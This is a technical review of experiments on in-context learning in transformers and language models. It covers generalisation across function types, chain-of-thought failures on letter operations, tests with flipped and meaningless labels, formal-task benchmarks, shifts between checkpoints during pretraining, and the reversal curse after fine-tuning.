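Wang and colleagues then trained a transformer on all three types and gave it four others: square roots, cubes, mixtures of linear and quadratic functions, and a different kind of neural network. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialists. They call this a "low-test-error preference", meaning that the model favours the trained type with the lowest error on the exemplars in the prompt. (The exemplars come from the test task, hence the name. The model never learns the answer to the query.)

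Their theory describes training tasks that fall into clusters, each with typical weights and typical inputs. If clusters α and β made up shares π_α and π_β of training, their relative influence after the prompt is

π̃_α / π̃_β = (π_α / π_β) · exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w)

Ψ_μ is positive when the prompt's inputs look more like those of α than those of β, and Ψ_w is positive when α's function fits the exemplars better than β's. In the slope example the inputs are equally typical of both slopes, so Ψ_μ is 0 and Ψ_w is the 7.5 in the exponent. The formula compares only trained tasks, so slope 2 can fit much better than slope 1 and still be a poor answer.

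One of the general proof's "mild" assumptions, read literally, requires the matrix xxᵀ for a single input x to have no eigenvalue below 1, which is impossible in more than one dimension because the matrix has rank one. The conclusion is probably more reliable than the theorem, because for a fixed list of tasks with Gaussian noise the preference follows directly from Bayes' rule, and the simulations are consistent with it.

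Large language models can also sort sentences into categories with arbitrary names, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative. Some researchers have read this as evidence that prompts teach new tasks. Wang and colleagues built a small version of the problem, in which the label for an input x is item number

⌊0.4 w·x⌋ + s

on a long list of vectors that stand in for words. The hidden weights w and the offset s stay the same within a prompt and change between prompts. To succeed, the model has to work out the query's category and copy the label of an exemplar in that category.

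Researchers trained three transformers with offsets up to 200, 1,000 and 2,000. In a test with offsets of 3,000 to 3,100, where every label was new, only the transformer trained on the widest range did well. When the researchers replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, training on a wider range no longer helped, even though a prompt of about 50 exemplars almost always contained the right label. Training on many labels had enabled the model to handle new names for categories it could already compute, but not to compute new categories. In the test it passed, the labels were out of distribution relative to training, but the type of rule was not.

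### When more varied training helps

Wang and colleagues increased the number of linear functions in training to as many as 1,000,000, far above the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, but saw no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks. Goddard and colleagues did get transformers to work on tasks far outside those they were trained on, by varying how widely the training tasks were spread.

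In the main experiment, each task is a linear function of 10 inputs, and its weights form a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. All training tasks lie in a cap within an angle φ of one pole. The tests cover narrow bands from that pole to the opposite one. With φ below about 120°, the transformers predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. With φ above that, they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, more than 50° from the nearest training task. Adding noise to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°.

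A 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere's surface in 10 dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, but the threshold was still near 120°, so the share of tasks covered can't be the whole explanation. Changing the transformer's depth from two layers to ten didn't move the threshold either.

A Bayesian average over the cap is the optimal method for the training distribution, but it gives no weight to tasks outside the cap. These transformers did better than that average near the opposite pole, and were able to do so only because they had not learned it exactly. With few exemplars, however, the specialised transformers beat least squares on tasks inside the cap. This is the same trade-off as between predicting 6 and predicting 9.

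Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying the angle of the cap and the number of distinct training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new tasks, even those inside the cap. Models trained on more tasks from a narrow cap generalised only within that cap. Models generalised over the whole sphere only when they were trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

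All the test functions were still linear, and even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in every direction. Goddard and colleagues contrast their result with that of Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to every training task.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, worked out how much such directions matter. They used a simplified linear transformer, similar to the one that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed, and derived its error in the limit of many dimensions. Let C_train and C_test be the covariance matrices of the training and test tasks, which record how much the tasks vary in each direction. The part of the error that depends on how these directions match is

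e_misalign = tr(C_test K) / d

where d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix K depends on C_train, the number of training tasks, the length of the prompts and the noise. It is large in directions where the training tasks varied little, so test tasks that vary in those directions are costly.

A cruder measure replaces K with the inverse of C_train. Suppose training tasks have variance 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. The measure falls to 0.56 if all the test variance is in the first direction and rises to 5 if it is all in the second.

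Letey and colleagues tested the measures on an ordinary two-layer transformer trained on linear functions. Across many test distributions, the rank correlation between e_misalign and the transformer's error was 0.99. The correlation was 0.96 for the cruder measure, so the simple idea that error is higher in weakly trained directions accounts for much of the predictive power. A standard similarity measure that ignores the effects of limited data had a correlation of only 0.39.

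In their solvable model, increasing the number of distinct training tasks could also raise error when the test tasks varied mainly in directions in which the training tasks varied little. This is probably because more tasks teach the model more firmly that those directions hardly matter. With few training tasks, the model did better if training concentrated more heavily on the main directions than the test did, so training on the test distribution itself was not always best.

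A change in the type of function is harder to express as an angle or a variance. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of generalisation. They call a type of function, such as all multiples of sin x, a "task", and a family of these types, such as all sums of two of them, a "problem". Intra-task generalisation means handling new multiples of a trained type. Intra-problem generalisation means handling new sums after training on at least one other sum, and inter-problem generalisation means handling sums after training only on single functions.

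Two transformers were trained on equal amounts of data, and both learned multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The baseline also learned sin 3x, while the other transformer learned sums of sin x and sin 2x. Neither trained on sums of sin x and cos 2x. Given at least 30 exemplars of such a sum, the baseline had a mean squared error of 0.061, not far below the 0.095 of random guessing, while the other transformer's error was 0.0002. Training on one combination had made the transformer much better at another it had not seen. The exception was sin x plus cos x, on which both did fairly well and the baseline was slightly better.

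Products gave a similar but weaker pattern. Error on sin x times cos 2x, which no model had trained on, fell from 0.023 to 0.008 after training on one other kind of product, and to 0.002 after training on four. However, sin x times cos x equals half of sin 2x, which the baseline had trained on, yet the baseline's error on this product was 0.027, more than half that of random guessing. Either the test functions differed from their description or the baseline failed on a familiar type, so the product results are weaker evidence than the results for sums.

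These studies seem to disagree about whether diversity helps, but they added different things to the training data and tested different changes:

| Study | What varied in training | Test functions | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raventós and colleagues | Number of linear functions | New linear functions from the same distribution | Success beyond about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ functions |
| Goddard and colleagues | Spread of linear functions | Linear functions outside the trained region | Success beyond about 120° |
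| Letey and colleagues | Number of linear functions | Linear functions that vary in other directions | Help or harm, depending on the directions |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of linear functions | Quadratic functions and neural networks | No gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether training included a sum | Other sums | Large gain for most sums |

Extra tasks help when they lead the model to a method that also works for the test function. Training on a million linear functions can teach a model to fit linear functions, but learning to fit quadratic ones would not reduce its error on any of them. When the training data includes a single kind of sum, learning to separate the two components does reduce the error, and the model can reuse that method. This explanation fits the results after the fact but doesn't predict where a threshold will fall, and Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of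 their 120° threshold to future work.

### Reasoning in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, partly in the hope that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem by breaking it into familiar steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on strings of letters. Operation F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so HUSP becomes UHFC. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so HUSP becomes USPH. Each problem consists of a string and two operations, and the model writes the string after the first operation, then the string after both.

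The models were 100% accurate on pairs of operations from training. After training on F1F1, F1F2 and F2F1, they got only 0.01% of final answers right on F2F2, although all the intermediate strings were correct. An example from a model trained only on F1F2 suggests why. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, then applied F2, as in all its training examples, and answered HFCU.

The reverse also happened when models trained on F1F2 were tested on F2F1. They always wrote the wrong intermediate string but always gave the right answer, because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result. The written steps do lead to the answer, but they follow the order from training instead of the order in the question. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat this as a sign that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

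Changing the length was just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often by padding or cutting the answer to four letters. Changing the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question reduced accuracy gradually. Deleting one of the two operations also turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, so the format test partly repeats the length test.

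To explain the failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is an upper limit, so a large Δ allows failure without predicting it. If F2F2 never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, although no loss can exceed B. The same useless limit would apply to a model that solved F2F2 perfectly.

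Low task diversity seems a better explanation. In a training set with only three pairs of operations, F1 always follows F2, so a model can learn that order and make no errors in training. Models quickly learned an unseen pair when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, much as one kind of sum had helped with others. With dozens of operations and hundreds of trained pairs, memorising the pairs would be harder, and the results might be quite different.

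In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that applying operations in a fixed order is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. Reasoning models do this in ordinary language, with words such as "wait", and the letter problems offer no opportunity for it. This is a good objection to the paper's broad conclusion, but reasoning also includes carrying out a sequence of operations, so failing to do that still matters.

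Goedecke also considers a model of about 600,000 parameters too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. An expanded version of the paper partly answers this by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and two fine-tuned language models. The fine-tuned models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, got 8.5% and 0.01% right on new pairs. Size alone evidently doesn't fix the problem. But fine-tuning on a few pairs may have taught these models the narrow habit. A fairer test of what they learned in pretraining would explain F1 and F2 in the prompt without changing the weights.

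Goedecke also complains that the paper doesn't compare the model with people, who also reason badly outside their expertise. A person who had practised three of the pairs would probably manage the fourth, but they would have years of experience combining instructions, which a model trained from scratch on letter strings lacks.

Transformers trained in other ways have generalised better to problems that need more steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on chains of length 12, with problems that needed at most four steps, generalised to problems that needed up to 11. The chain length never changed, however, whereas in the letter problems each extra step added a symbol to the question.

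Models can also fail on new inputs when the distribution has not changed. In a parity task, the model must determine whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) found that as the number of tasks grew, transformers that did not write out intermediate steps struggled on new inputs to the tasks they had trained on. An experiment on out-of-distribution reasoning therefore needs an in-distribution control, which Zhao and colleagues included.

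### From small models to large ones

Some of these patterns also appear in pretrained language models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on function fitting and found that it could learn new compositions of functions from a prompt only if the fine-tuning data had included some other compositions. Wang and colleagues gave a language model sentences with meaningless labels that could stand for sentiment, topic or location. With more exemplars, the model's predictions increasingly followed the criterion that fitted the exemplars, as the low-test-error preference would suggest.

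Another experiment tested whether Llama-3-8B could learn a random rule that sorted word vectors into 10 classes. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. It did far better at copying labels from repeated pairs. A GPT-2 trained on a smaller version of the classification task solved it, so transformers can learn such rules. But the classes in the Llama test depended on 30 of the 4,096 coordinates in the model's vector for each word, so the task was further from ordinary text than almost anything a user would ask.

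The effects are much smaller in practical tasks than on sums of sines, where error differed 300-fold. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to call software tools, using either requests that needed one tool or a mixture that included requests for several. On requests for several tools, the model trained on single calls scored 24.1% without exemplars and 26.3% with them, while the model with mixed training scored 29.0% and 32.0%. Mixed training raised the benefit of exemplars from 2.2 points to 3.0, but most of its lead was present without them.

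Thresholds such as 120° or 2¹⁴ functions don't carry over to large models. They are specific to particular sets of tasks, and nobody has a comparable measure of the angle between summarising a contract and translating a poem. The small experiments show that a transformer can generalise beyond its training tasks, and that it can succeed with new labels while failing on new rules. How often each happens in a large model depends on its training data.

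That dependence also makes the negative conclusion hard to test. Language models can identify authors from private messages and fit numerical functions from exemplars, but Wang and colleagues reply that the pretraining corpus may have contained similar tasks. They may be right, but one could say the same of almost any success when the corpus is unknown. A more informative test on a large model changes only the rule in the exemplars, for example by flipping their labels.

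## Experiments on whether examples in a prompt teach a new task

Suppose a prompt contains some film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and a language model then labels another review correctly. Its accuracy would be the same whether the examples taught it to tell positive reviews from negative ones or only indicated that the task was sentiment classification, which it may have already learned from the many reviews in its pretraining data.

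Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, speak of "task learning" when a model picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the exemplars, and of "task recognition" when the exemplars only help it identify a task it already knows. If a model relies on recognition alone, it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

p(y | x, exemplars as pairs) = p(y | x, the inputs, the labels)

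On the right-hand side the model has the same inputs and the same labels, but no information about which belongs to which. Experimenters can therefore separate learning from recognition by changing the labels:

| Labels in the prompt | "A great film" | "A dull film" | Answer to "A moving film" from recognition alone | Answer from learning the pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
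| Random | either | either | positive | no rule to learn |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | no basis for choosing | foo |

### Random labels

The first well-known test of this kind favoured the view that examples help a model recognise a task it already knows. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples to six language models, the largest being GPT-3. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Even labels that were always wrong preserved over 90% of the benefit of the examples in three of the four cases tested.

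Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the examples' inputs with unrelated text reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels reduced scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were allowed.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed this. They tested LLaMA and Falcon models with every number of exemplars that fit in the prompt, and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. Random labels almost always lowered that probability on tasks where correct labels helped. The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

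Accuracy can hide this effect. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the model still gets the question right, but the log-probability falls by ln(0.95/0.6), or 0.46. LLaMA-2 70B's average drop in log-probability on one set of film reviews was about that large (0.51). The harm from random labels also grew with the number of exemplars, so a test with only 16 exemplars understates it.

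These results show that models use the labels, but not that they learn a rule from correct labels. As Kossen and colleagues acknowledge, a capable model might detect that the labels in the prompt are random and answer randomly too. Their stronger evidence is the test on private messages mentioned in the previous section. Two of the researchers asked models which of the two had written each message in their correspondence, and all the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing. The models may well have been able to identify authors already, but they could only have learned how these two people write from the exemplars.

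### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the examples' labels but scored the answers against the original ones, so a model that followed the examples would get a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing every answer. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override earlier knowledge emerges as models get larger.

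Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models also followed flipped labels more often than chance, but with less confidence than they followed correct ones. This gap remained even with the longest prompts the models could take. The team inferred that examples in a prompt cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining, although the models they tested could take only short prompts by current standards.

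Following flipped labels is not always desirable. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) treats the same behaviour as sensitivity to noise, and a user who mislabelled some examples by accident would want the model to ignore the mistakes. Training also affects whether a model follows flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31% with flipped labels, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never scored below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, although the training included no flipped labels. A model can therefore fail this test because it relies more on prior knowledge than on the examples, rather than because it cannot learn from them.

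Meaningless labels, such as numbers, avoid the conflict. Pan and colleagues compared them with random labels on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples, though even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model did better than guessing by about 10 points. With numbers as labels, accuracy rose with model size and with the number of examples, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to match its accuracy with correct, natural labels.

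This is good evidence that large models learn from the pairs, but they may learn little from them. A model could recognise from the reviews that the task is about sentiment, and then learn only that "0" stands for positive. Pan and colleagues concede that such learning might count as an advanced form of recognition. Wang and colleagues' small transformers likewise learned new names but not new categories.

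Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, made recognition harder by replacing some of the words in the inputs. In one condition they used the same replacement for a word every time, so every "love" became "today". In the other they chose a new random replacement each time. Both conditions hid the same words, so the remaining words should have helped equally, but only the consistent replacements could be inferred from the examples.

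With 20 examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher under consistent replacement in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The average difference was only about 3 points, and it was no larger in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in one with 8 billion. The models could have improved by decoding the cipher or just by using the tendency of words such as "today" to appear in positive reviews, but in either case the information must have come from the prompt.

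Recent experiments with flipped labels don't point to a simple size threshold. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on up to eight exemplars and concluded that the models cannot flip their labels. With eight flipped exemplars, about 52% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on film reviews followed the flipped labels. That is close to chance, but accuracy had fallen by only 5 to 10 points with one flipped exemplar and fell by more than 40 with eight, so the effect was still growing when the test stopped.

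*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned consistently wrong answers on some tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), by contrast, prompting worked very poorly on a puzzle in which models had to work out whether a route returned to its start and then give the opposite answer. The difficulty of the underlying task evidently matters as well as the size of the model.

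Learning and recognition can also occur together. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to different attention heads, units that work in parallel within each layer of a transformer. A model's accuracy may therefore reflect both.

### Adding more exemplars

A model that only has to recognise the task should need few exemplars, while one that is learning a rule should keep improving with more. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models on the familiar task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A few exemplars generally worked about as well as many. On Fang and colleagues' ciphered product reviews, which were much less familiar, the advantage of consistent replacement grew from 4.7 points with five exemplars to 10.1 with 50, but it did not grow on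 their sentence-completion task.

Prompts can now hold hundreds of examples, and using that many is called many-shot learning. The models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) improved at first as examples were added, then got worse, with a sharp drop beyond 900. Adding examples doesn't remove the information already in a prompt, so the drop suggests that these models had trouble using very long prompts. It doesn't show that they had learned all there was to learn from the examples.

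### A test on nine formal tasks

The largest of these studies avoids natural-language data almost entirely. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, revised in February 2026, starts from a formal definition. It adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees examples from a distribution P and has learned the task if, for data from any other distribution Q over the same inputs,

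Pr(error on data from Q ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure, both below one half. In-context learning fits this form if the exemplars come from P and the query from Q.

De Wynter's definition is much more demanding than Valiant's framework, though de Wynter describes it as a rewording. The usual version allows any distribution but draws the training and test examples from the same one. If the test distribution Q can be anything, a single mistake is enough to fail. Suppose a learner gets one string in a million wrong. A distribution that produces that string 99% of the time gives the learner an error rate of at least 99%. A model can therefore fail de Wynter's definition and still have learned in the usual sense.

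The experiments apply a milder standard, with one test set that has no distribution shift and four with increasing shift for each task. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 examples. Some prompts contained only examples, while others added a description of the task, the code that generated the data, an automatically optimised instruction or worked reasoning steps. In "word salad" prompts, random words replaced the description. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

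The table gives percentages, averaged over the models, for the best combination of prompt and number of exemplars. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items to detect memorisation, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%. Guessing gives 50% on every task except the last.

| Task | Best average | Exemplars at the best average | Best average with word salad | Best simple baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
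| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 50 | 92 | 87 (nearest neighbours) |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 89 | 100 | 68 | none |
| Is a vending machine's stated balance right? | 81 | 10 | 78 | 84 (decision tree) |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 100 | 80 | 95 (neural network) |
| Do some moves fill the gap in a maze path? | 77 | 100 | 74 | none |
| Do some operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 50 | 56 | 72 (nearest neighbours) |
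| Do some moves solve a maze? | 63 | 50 | 54 | none |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 100 | 51 | 72 (nearest neighbours) |
| What is the vending machine's balance? | 16 | 5 | 8 | none |

Seven of the nine tasks had their best result at 50 or 100 exemplars, many more than people usually put in a prompt. Four of these did best at 100, the most de Wynter tried, so accuracy might have kept rising with more.

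De Wynter emphasises the gaps between related tasks, such as the 31 points between finding "abcabb" and checking a maze solution. These tasks are related because a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can do either. This describes how much memory a correct procedure needs, but is a poor guide to how hard the procedure is to find from examples. The inputs also differ in length, averaging more than 400 characters for the maze problems and about 40 for the strings. Still, the gap shows that success on one formal task is weak evidence of success on another in the same class.

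Five of the tasks had simple baselines for comparison, including a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a nearest-neighbours program, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. The best baseline beat the language models' average on three of these tasks, but the best single language model beat the baseline on all of them except counting zeros. The baselines trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100, so the baselines' wins are weaker evidence against the language models than they would be with equal data.

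The baseline's perfect result on that task is suspicious, because a small neural network normally needs far more than 2,000 examples to learn to tell whether a count is even. The strings may have contained some easier clue. Other kinds of data have produced a different ranking. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models predicted new numerical functions far better than a nearest-neighbour method did, with errors close to those of Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical technique.

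### Nonsense instructions and shifted queries

De Wynter argues that instructions should matter less and less as exemplars accumulate. If each part of the prompt counts as independent evidence for an answer y, then

p(y | prompt) ∝ p(y) · p(instruction | y) · p(exemplar 1 | y) · … · p(exemplar k | y)

apart from a factor for the query. The instruction contributes one factor and the exemplars contribute k, so the instruction's influence fades if each factor counts about equally. But an instruction can state the whole rule, which one exemplar can't do.

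The results support the argument on only some of the tasks. With enough examples, word-salad prompts came within 3 points of the best prompt on four of the nine tasks. They fell 17 points short on the stack task and 21 on the graph task, and did no better than guessing on reversed strings. De Wynter counts several of these as near matches because the results varied so much between models.

The prompts with nonsense instructions are also more relevant to whether the models learn from the exemplars. The real description of the zero-counting task gives the rule that the label is 1 if the number of zeros is even. A model with that description only has to apply the rule, while a model with word salad has to find it in the exemplars. The 80% accuracy with word salad therefore shows that the models extracted something useful from the exemplars, even if it was only a shortcut.

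Shifting the queries reduced accuracy slightly on average. De Wynter fitted a line to the results across the five test sets, and for most types of prompt its slope implies a loss of about 2 points between the unshifted set and the most shifted one. For prompts with worked reasoning, the loss was between 5 and 6 points on average and about 11 for GPT-4o. These averages include short prompts on which the models already did badly and had little accuracy to lose, so the effect on a model that has nearly mastered a task could be larger.

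The shift lengthened strings in the reversal task from an average of 86 characters to 567, but left those in the zero-counting task about the same length. Some of the losses may therefore come from difficulty applying a rule to a longer input rather than from failure to learn it.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. This seems fair for the models and conditions tested. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had only three tokens for the answer except when the prompt included worked reasoning. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which can propose a rule, check it against the exemplars and revise it before answering, but expects them to do better while remaining uneven across tasks and sensitive to shifts.

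The artificial data also removes knowledge that models would normally use in a task. This helps isolate what the exemplars contribute, but it means the accuracy figures predict performance on ordinary requests poorly. For example, a manager who uses a model to sort customer messages wants it to apply its existing knowledge of refunds.

### Switching strategies during pretraining

The same examples in a prompt can fit more than one rule, and the one a model tends to follow can change during its training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining) from two families of open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus.

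One prompt gave the solved problems 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence of answers (1, 2, 3) gives 4, while one that does the arithmetic gives 8. On problems like this, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell from 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining to 0% after 2.19 trillion, then rose to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

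The model could probably still subtract, because its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics problems, changed smoothly over the same training. A single further training step made almost no difference to the answers, so the change must have built up over many steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

Subtraction is a familiar task, so this test compares copying a pattern with recognising a task. A second test, which flipped the labels on eight datasets, came closer to measuring learning. Large models switched back and forth between the original and flipped labels, while small models consistently kept to the original labels on IMDB, a set of long film reviews.

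Wen and colleagues suggest that different circuits compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one dominates. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either copying or arithmetic, and its behaviour settled into whichever the data favoured. This supports the role of the data, but the claim about circuits goes beyond most of their evidence, which concerns the models' answers.

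No single mechanism in the model controls how it responds to flipped labels, either. Across checkpoints, results with flipped labels on IMDB and on another set of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic classification was below 0.1. Testing a slightly later checkpoint or a different dataset could therefore easily lead a researcher to the opposite conclusion.

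### What a rising accuracy curve proves

If accuracy rises as exemplars are added to a prompt and the test questions stay the same, the exemplars are helping, but the improvement may have little to do with learning a rule. In one of de Wynter's control experiments, GPT-4o received random labels in both the exemplars and the test, so there was no rule to learn and it could beat 50% only by luck. With prompts that contained only exemplars, its accuracy still rose by an average of 7.7 points at each step from 2 exemplars to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, compared with 12.7 points per step with real labels.

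The likely reason is that de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and the examples showed the model what a valid answer looked like. When a description already gave the format, the rise was only 0.1 points per step with random labels and about 1.4 with real ones. But format explains only part of the rise, since leaving out the invalid answers only reduced the average across all four models and the main types of prompt from 5.4 points per step to 4.7.

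A more informative measure is how far the curve rises above a control curve from prompts with the same inputs, labels and format but no usable link between inputs and labels. Random labels and Fang and colleagues' inconsistent ciphers both provide such a control. A gap between the curves is evidence that the model used the input-label pairs. It could still have learned only new names for familiar categories, or a shortcut that works on those particular inputs. Queries from a shifted distribution can expose a shortcut, provided the model can handle the longer or stranger inputs when it already knows the rule.

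A flat curve is equally ambiguous, because the examples may have taught the model nothing, the instruction may already have stated the rule, or the first few examples may have been enough to teach it.

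## Experiments that compare learning from a prompt with further training

A shop can give a language model its new refund policy by pasting it into every prompt or by fine-tuning the model on documents that contain it. Both are forms of adaptation, a change in performance on a task caused by information the model receives after pretraining. To compare them, researchers give a model the same material each way and then ask questions that the material answers only indirectly. They usually invent the material so that the model can't answer from what it learned in pretraining.

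### Facts stated in one direction

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact that it can then use in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts with the description first and 30 with the name first, each in 30 wordings. On the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name.

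After training on facts that put the name first, the model answered 50.0% of questions correctly in the trained order and 0% in reverse. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts that appeared in both orders didn't help. But when a fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

The training objective suggests why. Fine-tuning on "A is B" raises

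p(B | "A is")

while the reversed question depends on

p(A | "B is")

Training on a sentence of the form "A is B" rewards the model for raising the probability of B after A, but not the probability of A after B, which is a separate output of the same network. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may store information about B with the model's representation of A, without storing anything about A with its representation of B. When the sentence is in the prompt, both A and B are present while the model answers, and attention can connect them in either direction.

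GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those cases. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order had appeared in GPT-4's training data. They also tested the second direction only on pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, which makes the gap look larger.

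### Invented words, syllogisms and held-out categories

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of inference. The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. They then tested whether the model assigned the highest probability to the right answer among several.

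The model reversed the facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in the prompt. After plain fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from picking at random among the four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. The near-zero score therefore reflects both a failure to learn the reversed facts and a strong tendency to complete sentences with certain names.

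The other datasets used nonsense words. One had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Learning from the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Another had 69 syllogisms. For example, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp from the statements that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, perhaps because some valid conclusions follow from word associations alone, but learning from the prompt worked much better.

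The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships between them but nonsense names. "Gruds" stood for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short articles and tested reworded facts, reversals, syllogisms and "held-out" categories. For a held-out category, the articles gave only its parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. For example, if the only fact given about gruds is that they are abmes, the model must use the facts about abmes to conclude that gruds are rony.

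Learning from the prompt also worked better overall on this dataset, but it had almost no advantage on the held-out categories, which stayed difficult under both methods. Plain fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals, in contrast to the celebrity result. Lampinen and colleagues think the surrounding facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds.

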